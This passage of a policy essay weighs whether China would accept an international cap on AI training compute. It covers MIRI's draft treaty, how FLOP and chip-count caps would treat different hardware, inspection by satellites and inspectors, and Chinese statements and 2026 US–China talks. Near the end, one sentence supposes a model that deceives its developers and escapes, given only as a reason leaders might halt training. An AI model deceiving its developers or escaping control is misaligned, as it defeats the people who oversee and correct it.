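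The draft does well on self-binding and purpose. Both the United States and China would stop their largest training runs, and monitored runs would need written approval from inspectors of both countries. The draft does less well on authorship for other states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives decisions to an Executive Council that initially consists of the US and Chinese governments, each with a veto. Other states could join the agreement, and the council could admit more members but would not have to. China has spent years asking for a larger voice for developing countries, and it would have to explain why it had accepted a council with only two members.

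The clauses on hardware are more awkward for China. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the council's consensus even between parties to the agreement, so the United States could veto the sale of a lithography machine to China. The draft also restricts research on faster or more efficient AI chips and on better ways of making them. These rules apply to both countries, but together they could stop China from closing the gap in chips that American export controls are meant to maintain.

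The draft includes these clauses because of a real risk that a country might join, build up a chip industry under the treaty's protection, and then leave. But the clauses would also make a temporary American advantage permanent, and China could fairly describe the result as a technology barrier that it had itself agreed to. A negotiator who wanted to keep the training cap would do well to offer a concession on equipment.

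### Counting operations and counting chips

How a treaty counts compute can matter as much as the number it chooses. Take two countries that both want to train a model with 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. The first has chips that each perform 4×10^14 useful operations per second, about 40 percent of the rated 16-bit speed of an Nvidia H100. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so each chip contributes about 3.1×10^21 operations, and the run takes about 32,000 chips. (MIRI's own estimates need fewer chips because they assume less precise arithmetic, at about two and a half times this speed.)

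The second country can't buy those chips, and its own are a third as fast, so it needs about 96,000 of them for the same run. It will also pay for more buildings and cables, and probably for much more electricity.

| Rule | Country with fast chips | Country with chips a third as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 10^26 FLOP per run | 10^26 FLOP, with about 32,000 chips | 10^26 FLOP, with about 96,000 chips |
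| Cap of 32,000 chips, 90-day run | 10^26 FLOP | About 3.3×10^25 FLOP |

A cap in FLOP allows both countries the same training run, though one pays more for it. A cap of 32,000 chips for each country would give the second a third of the first's compute. The second country could still reach 10^26 FLOP, but each model would take nine months (270 days) instead of three, so its laboratory would have fewer chances to correct mistakes.

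If the second country's chips are slow because of export controls, a cap on the number of chips would write the effect of those controls into the treaty. China would have a strong objection to such a cap, whether or not it accepted the danger.

The obvious fix is to count chips by how much work they can do. MIRI's draft uses "H100-equivalents", so three chips a third as fast as an H100 would count as one. But it also requires monitoring for any cluster with more total memory than 16 H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes. If each slower chip has as much memory as an H100, a country using them would cross that threshold at 17 chips, with only about a third of the computing speed of 17 H100s. The memory condition is meant to catch training spread over many small sites, and it triggers monitoring, not a ban, but it shows how a neutral definition can burden one country's hardware more than another's.

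### Caps on total chips

A cap on a country's total number of chips would restrict every other use of them as well as frontier training, and it is hard to reconcile with the Action Plan's call to build computing power faster. One practical advantage is that inspectors can count chips without knowing what is running on them.

No published proposal in the table fixes a national total, though several come close by limiting chip production. MIRI's draft would let the council limit the world's annual output of AI chips, while allowing enough to replace old chips and support "modest expansion". Al Ramiah and colleagues also include production caps.

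A treaty that froze existing stocks would leave compute very unevenly distributed. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. It also reports that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one site Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major known concentration of AI chips. A freeze would hurt several American allies at least as badly as China. A common ceiling, or one adjusted for population, would pass the test on countries that are behind, but the United States would have to shut down or give away machines that cost its companies hundreds of billions of dollars.

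A low cap would give poorer countries the same training rights as richer ones, but it would be harder to verify than a high cap. Satellites can usually spot a data centre of 10,000 H100s or more, which draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 32,000 chips would be hard to miss unless the owner took trouble to hide it, while a run of just over 10^24 FLOP on 320 chips would be close to invisible from outside. Enforcing the low cap would send inspectors into ordinary buildings, which a government attached to digital sovereignty would like least.

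Machines couldn't replace the inspectors soon either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the international proposals depend on tools that don't yet exist at the necessary standard, including meters on the chip and cryptographic proof of what a laboratory trained. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that even with good tools, each side must trust the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the other side's first declaration of its chips, and must believe that nobody is using inspections to spy. Joint control makes each side exposed to the other, which reduces that problem but doesn't remove it.

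Some American critics think the whole approach is mistaken. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) calls it a category error to treat AI like a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap, because AI is a general-purpose capability and the competition is over industrial inputs such as factories and talent. It adds that China gains if everyone else slows down, because China is behind. This argument and the worry that a cap preserves the American lead can both be true, since a cap keeps today's gap from growing, which helps China, and from closing, which helps the United States.

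### The lead that a cap preserves

Even a cap in FLOP would favor companies that have already trained large models. If a treaty banned training runs above 10^26 FLOP, companies that had already used 3×10^26 would keep their models, and nobody else could legally train an equal. MIRI counts about 30 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as of 2025. Its draft would let people keep using old models but forbid further training on them above 10^23 FLOP, which would limit how much the leaders could improve them.

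How long the lead would last depends on how high the cap is and how fast algorithms improve. The draft cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a laboratory held to 10^26 FLOP could match a model trained with 3×10^26 in about a year. A laboratory held to 10^24 would need a little over five years. But the draft's research restrictions are meant to prevent this progress, because it would also let someone build a forbidden system within the cap.

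*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) reaches a similar result with a formal model. In the model, a follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, but it has less to learn as the gap narrows. A leader that pauses therefore stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead would suggest. The model also gives a reason to distrust permanent agreements. If chips keep accumulating during a pause, a country that cheats can more quickly reach the level where the leader stopped, leaving the others less time to respond. In one of Gan's examples, cooperation holds for about 19 months.

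Some treaties have reduced an existing lead by destroying part of it. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which MIRI's draft cites, the United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. An equivalent rule for AI would require companies to delete the weights of models trained above the cap. The draft doesn't call for this, and it would be useless for models whose weights are already public. For private models, deletion would be the most direct remedy, but also the one the leading companies would oppose most.

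Raising the ceiling on a schedule is gentler. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement presents *Plan A* as a response to a dangerous race. Under the plan, as *Introducing Plan A* describes it, the United States and China would raise a common ceiling at the same rate and the same time. Countries that had fallen behind would at least know when they could advance. It is hard to decide what justifies each increase, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) observes that it remains unclear which conditions should govern relaxing such limits. If the United States and China decide alone, they could raise the ceiling when it suited their own laboratories.

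### Sharing models and computing power

The Chinese texts suggest a different remedy for countries that a cap leaves without the best models. Those who have the models could share access to them, or share the machines. China already asks for shared infrastructure in the Action Plan, and its 2026 cooperation plan offers computing services to developing countries. *Plan A* would give other countries data centres on their own territory, access to the models and part of the wealth that AI produces, in return for following the rules. *Plan A* predicts that under this arrangement about ten companies, in three to six countries, would have at least a quarter of the leading laboratory's compute by 2035.

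One objection is that sharing spreads the danger it is supposed to compensate for. *The Closing Window* (2026), which argues for keeping restraint possible, says that containing a dangerous model once it exists may be prohibitively hard, and that not training it would be far easier. More users mean more people who might misuse a model, and more data centres mean more sites to inspect and more chips that a government could seize if it left the agreement.

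The objection is stronger for some forms of access than for others. Access to a hosted model spreads the least danger, because the owner keeps the weights, can refuse dangerous requests and can withdraw a model that turns out to be unsafe. It also gives the user the least independence. A ministry in Jakarta that relied on a model hosted in Virginia or Hangzhou could lose access within hours, so China's complaint about cut-off supplies would apply to services as well as chips. A treaty could promise continued access and let a neutral body judge any suspension, which would help as long as the host complied.

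Shared computing power gives more independence and carries more risk. Giving states time on a monitored machine, with the cap enforced by its operator, is a reasonable compromise. Handing over a data centre outright is riskier, particularly if the treaty lets members leave. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the other members could try to make sure that the departing state kept no means of building superintelligence, which might include taking back the chips it had joined to get.

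Some have suggested one shared laboratory, exempt from the compute cap, whose results would belong to everyone. An earlier draft, *International treaty for global compute caps*, promises to distribute the benefits of safe AI globally but does not include such a laboratory. A commenter on the draft called such an exemption a very bad idea, because the case for a cap is that nobody knows how to build these systems safely, and that includes an international organisation. This objection seems right if the fear is loss of control, but it is less convincing if the fear is that one country will use AI to dominate the rest, a concern found in most of China's texts.

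China has favoured open source since 2023, and openly releasing model weights would spread access furthest, but a release cannot be undone. *Plan A* would stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030 and have them publish their research methods instead, so that any company with enough compute could build a comparable system under the same ceiling. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* is favourable to the plan overall but questions this part, because a less idealistic government could ban open weights without requiring companies to publish their methods.

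## Whether China would accept a binding limit

Beijing could refuse to sign a compute limit even if it were compatible with everything China has published on AI. China took no position on a compute cap in its multilateral texts, in Xi Jinping's speech of July 2026 or in its official account of Xi's meeting with President Trump that November. A forecast therefore has to rest on how the government has behaved in comparable cases, and people can read the texts in at least three ways.

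### Three readings of the same texts

On one reading, China will reject any limit that slows it down while it is catching up. Its complaints about barriers, its claim of an equal right to develop AI and its preference for gradual rules all serve the interests of a country that still has much to build. A cap would stop China before it caught up, even if the leading country had to stop too. Sheehan and Singer write that AI could also help China with deflation and an ageing population, and they judge that it weighs opportunities above risks in practice as well as in rhetoric. They don't conclude that it would refuse every limit. That is an inference from their work and from remarks such as Liu Bochao's in 2023 that common development is the foundation for cooperation on governance.

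Another reading is that China objects only to limits that others impose on it. Nearly all its complaints are about restrictions imposed by a foreign government or a closed group. China lets inspectors into its chemical plants under a treaty that applies the same ban to every member, and it keeps asking for a larger UN role in governing AI. If so, China would be open to negotiating a compute limit that it had helped to write at the UN. MIRI's paper on promising signals from China comes closest to this view in print, but it offers grounds for hope and doesn't predict that Beijing would sign a cap, so this reading is mostly inferred too.

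The most sceptical reading is that the texts are diplomatic tools and that China's policy will depend on its position in the AI race. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group comes close to this view in *Forum*, a set of expert comments on Xi's July speech published by DigiChina, a Stanford University project. Lu writes that Chinese decision makers treated the safety of general-purpose models as a distant concern while their own models lagged, and have given it more weight now that those models are near the frontier. Lu leaves open whether the change is "strategic or opportunistic". Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło's argument that China keeps its UN language vague to preserve its freedom of action at home also supports this reading.

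### The pause button

Zhang Jun's speech to the UN Security Council on 18 July 2023 is good early evidence that China takes the danger from AI seriously. According to the Council's record, Zhang wanted to stop AI from "running away from us like a wild horse" and to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur". He called safety a bottom line, and he mentioned a pause button as part of a call to test AI throughout its life cycle.

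Zhang's remedies were milder. He proposed "guiding principles" that countries would work out by consensus, and he wanted each country to build a system suited to its own conditions and stage of development. He also said China would "continue to prioritize development". He didn't suggest that an international body should control the pause button, or that anyone should press it before a training run began.

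Mozambique's delegate went further at the same meeting, saying that states would have to negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor AI's use if credible evidence emerged that it posed an existential risk. The delegate also pointed out that computing power is unevenly distributed globally, so a poor country can evidently want both more access and a treaty. The proposal was easy for Mozambique because it had no frontier laboratories to restrain. But Zhang made no such promise, even though one that depended on future evidence would also have constrained China little in 2023.

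### What China has signed

China has since had several chances to sign declarations on AI risk. None of those in the table is a treaty.

| Date | Text | Subject | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Call to action, The Hague | Responsible use of military AI | Endorsed |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, Britain | Risks of the most capable AI models | Signed |
| May 2024 | Ministerial statement, Seoul | Includes work on thresholds for severe risk | Did not sign |
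| September 2024 | Blueprint for action, Seoul | More detailed guidance on military AI | Did not endorse |
| November 2024 | Biden–Xi understanding, Lima | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Agreed |
| February 2025 | Paris statement | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Signed |

The Bletchley Declaration is the most relevant of China's multilateral AI texts to a compute limit. Its signatories accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intentionally or not, partly because of problems controlling them. China signed two weeks after the United States tightened its chip controls, so anger about chips didn't stop it from accepting the main premise of a safety limit.

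But signing the declaration committed China to very little. It sets no numerical limits, requires no inspections and bans nothing, so a government that opposed all caps could have signed it. The same is true of the Paris statement, which the United States and Britain declined to sign.

China signed the broad civilian statements from Bletchley and Paris but not the one from Seoul, which asked governments to work on thresholds for levels of risk. These were not compute thresholds, but they came closer to a limit than anything in the other two texts. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, and China may have objected more to the other participants than to the text, since Britain and South Korea hosted the Seoul summit and American allies dominated it.

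### Weapons, warheads and the test ban

Since 2018 China has said it favours banning the use, but not the development, of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Its definition covers only weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would restrict China almost not at all. A comparable limit on compute would be a cap set far above any training run that a company was planning.

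The understanding that Xi reached with President Biden in Lima in November 2024 is more encouraging. Both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side could verify the other's compliance, and neither had announced a plan to give AI that control. But the rule applied equally to both countries, and China agreed to it directly with the United States, outside the UN. That suggests China cares more about having helped to write a rule than about where it is negotiated.

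China is much more reluctant to accept numerical limits on something it has less of. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that China has long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia. In Shenzhen on 19 November, it joined both countries in promising a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, with no timetable and no commitment to cut weapons. China also has less computing power than the United States, so by analogy it would agree to discuss compute but refuse a numerical limit.

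The nuclear test ban is a better precedent for China accepting a binding limit. China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. The treaty applied the same ban to everyone, but it left the United States with far more test data, since it had carried out more than 1,000 tests to China's 45. But China had carried out its last test less than two months before signing, and evidently wanted to finish that series of tests first. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty.

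So China has at least once signed a limit that preserved another country's lead, after it had what it thought it needed. If it treated compute the same way, it might be willing to discuss a cap once Chinese chipmakers could supply its laboratories without American help. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks that is probably many years away, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

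### The 2026 talks with Washington

The US and Chinese governments discussed AI repeatedly in the autumn of 2026. Their teams discussed it in September during economic and trade consultations, which Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes as "candid, in-depth and constructive". Trump and Xi then agreed to set up a safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general, so the name does not mean the talks will focus on superintelligent systems.

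Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, discuss how to keep human judgement in command, and alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow development.

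An alert system and shared testing methods could be a useful start toward a compute threshold. If the two governments told each other about serious incidents, also reporting very large training runs would be a fairly small step. But an incident alert comes after something has gone wrong, and neither government has said it wants to add training runs to the channel.

When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). He had asked the same of all countries in July. The new American rule on rented computing power took effect the day of the meeting, but Xinhua's account doesn't mention chips. China's account of the two governments' first formal AI talks, held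 in Geneva in May 2024, did include a protest against American restrictions.

Xi may well have complained about chips in private. But China evidently no longer insists, if it ever did, that Washington relax its chip controls before the two sides discuss AI safety. This counts against the strictest version of the view that development must come first, though China might still refuse to sign a limit while the controls remain.

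Bessent reported a further agreement on his return. According to AsiaOne, he told CNBC that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first rule is broader, because it also covers decisions that are not major. Neither rule appears in Xinhua's account of the meeting. China confirmed the narrower understanding of 2024, but until it confirms this agreement, Bessent's account is mainly evidence of what Washington thinks Xi accepted.

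Trump said at the summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). While the United States holds that position, China can call for global governance with little risk of being bound by it. China's general statements in favour of human control are therefore weaker evidence of its intentions than they would be if the United States were ready to negotiate.

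The same circumstances make China's silence on compute more informative. A Chinese proposal for a universal cap would have embarrassed Washington and pleased many other governments, and Trump would almost certainly have rejected it. China had little to lose by proposing a cap unless it worried that a later American president might accept, or that the proposal would make its own complaints about chips harder to defend. It is also possible that its officials do not think of AI risk in terms of compute.

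### Beijing's answer to calls for a slowdown

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that the AI industry must slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI called for slower frontier development the same weekend. Amodei wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). But he also called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger to the world and asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them.

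China's response was hostile. The commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun spoke more generally, saying that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only hamper governance and asking all parties to promote "open and inclusive development" (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance*, 2026).

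Neither ministry said that slowing down was wrong in itself, though Guo called for development and did not endorse a slowdown. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator whom the Global Times quoted, explained the objection most clearly. According to Stan's summary, Xiang complained that Amodei accepted the need for Chinese cooperation while advocating restrictions on chips, computing power and models to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University added that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, which gives it a commercial reason to want them held back.

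These reactions fit the view that China objects to limits that others impose, but they can't confirm it. Amodei had combined a slowdown with chip restrictions, and a government that opposed only the restrictions would have responded in much the same way as one that opposed both. A proposal for an equal slowdown that left out chip sales would be a better test. The ministries were also responding to an argument rather than to an actual pause.

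Not all Chinese officials dismissed the risks. Castillo and Chan report that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called on the country to speed up work on a system for preventing and managing AI security risks. The ministry mainly handles counter-espionage and political security, so its head may have been as worried about spies and dissent as about losing control of AI models.

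### Keeping the strongest models at home

While asking other countries to share AI, China was considering whether to share less of its own. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (Potkin, 2026) reports that in the weeks before 7 July 2026, China's commerce ministry led meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models. Potkin's unnamed sources said the limits might cover both closed and more open models, and perhaps only future ones. Officials also discussed treating the theft or leak of AI technology as an offence under national security law.

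Potkin points to a May roundtable of Chinese legal experts for hints of how this might work. They proposed a simple filing for basic open-source tools and security reviews for more advanced ones. Their proposal would bar developers from releasing the most sensitive frontier models publicly, or let them offer those models only inside China. By October the government had introduced new export controls on AI.

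The proposals show that Chinese experts are willing to forbid the release of frontier models. A laboratory could still train a model of any size and keep it in the country, so the restriction would protect Chinese technology without slowing Chinese development. It would also treat users differently depending on where they are, which is what China objects to in American chip controls.

Safety may still have been part of the motive. Two of Potkin's sources said that Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Anthropic's Mythos model could exploit flaws in software and that Washington might use it against China. That fear gives the government a reason to keep similar Chinese models away from criminals, but an even stronger reason to build them. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, has said that China needs its own Mythos. Fear of a rival's model is therefore likely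 to make China less willing to accept a training cap unless the cap also covers the rival.

Ten days after the report, Xi reaffirmed China's commitment to open source in a speech in Shanghai. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China suggests a reason in the DigiChina forum: popular open models give China a rare chance to make the world depend on its technology. The contrast between the speech and the meetings is the strongest evidence that China's texts are diplomatic tools. But governments often discuss options they later drop, and China could control a few frontier models and still release the rest openly.

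### What specialists make of "loss of control"

Rebecca Arcesati of the Berlin-based Mercator Institute for China Studies thinks Xi's mention of loss of control (失控) in July was new and important. She writes in the DigiChina forum that Xi had raised it in January at a study session of the Politburo, the party's top leadership, but about future technologies in general. As far as she knows, the July speech was the first time he applied it specifically to AI, and he did so in public.

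Arcesati doubts that Xi meant what Western safety researchers mean. In Chinese policy, "controllability" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She reads an essay published the day before the speech in the party's main theoretical journal as suggesting a broad idea of human control, which includes preserving people's own judgement and power as they rely on machines more. She is less sure of her doubt because Xi distinguished "inherent" risks of AI from secondary ones, which may mean he worries about flaws in the models themselves and not only about how people use them.

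The difference matters for a compute limit. If leaders fear that a model might deceive its developers and escape, they have a reason to stop a training run. If they instead fear that citizens will stop thinking for themselves, or that a chatbot will criticise the party, they can regulate the finished product and let training continue. Arcesati is also unsure whether the proposed restrictions on Chinese models come from fear of misaligned AI or from a wish to stop know-how from leaking abroad.

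The conference discussions tended to focus on finished products. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America attended smaller sessions on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Speakers there asked who should be liable for an agent's actions and whether humanoid robots should have identity cards. Schaefer expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may release, which would add to the domestic burden. But she also expects China to keep prioritizing development and stability over short-term gains.

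Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, doubts that Beijing would put promises of equality and diversity above its political preferences. Taiwan, for example, is building its own language model to reduce its dependence on Chinese data, and she can't imagine Beijing supporting the project, despite Xi's call to respect other cultures. Taiwan is an extreme case because China claims the island as its territory, so the example is better evidence about the limits of China's general promises than about a treaty with Washington.

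Lu is more hopeful. She notes that over 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state signed the Call for AI Red Lines in 2025, which urged governments to agree on binding limits at the UN. She thinks China has a growing incentive to show that it shares the signatories' concerns. It is unclear whether Beijing responded officially, though the November 2026 *Qiushi* commentary also called for red lines. Lu acknowledges that China still emphasises the safety of applications and places only modest requirements on the underlying models.

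### Which position in the race favours a limit

China signed the Bletchley Declaration and Zhang asked for a pause button in 2023, when Chinese models were well behind American ones, so Lu's explanation, competitive position, can't explain why China first raised safety concerns. It may explain why Xi now raises them himself, since Lu's point is that safety used to come last in leaders' speeches.

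Even if China's policy depends on its position in the AI race, falling behind could lead it to welcome a cap because the leader would hit it first, or to reject one because it would never catch up. A country that is level gives up no advantage by stopping when its rival does, while a country that is ahead gives up its lead. On this reasoning, China would be most willing to accept a limit when it was roughly level with the United States, provided each side could check that the other had stopped.

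China's best models are close to the American frontier, though its chips are well behind. A FLOP cap set at about the size of China's largest training runs would initially restrain only American laboratories, so even a cynical Chinese government might favor it. The government would like the cap less if the treaty also restricted chipmaking equipment, as MIRI's draft does.

Some Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing and called on governments to register training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability. The group included Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who won the Turing Award in computer science. They spoke for themselves and asked for registration, not a cap. But if Chinese officials wanted a compute threshold, they could find respected scientists at home to help design it.

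Such a threshold seems much more plausible than a ban in the new dialogue with Washington. Giving early notice of large training runs, as MIRI suggests, would not slow China down, and China would have helped write the rule. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and their governments have agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship. A notice requirement would be a modest addition to that plan, and China's response to the proposal would be better evidence of its intentions than further speeches about human control.
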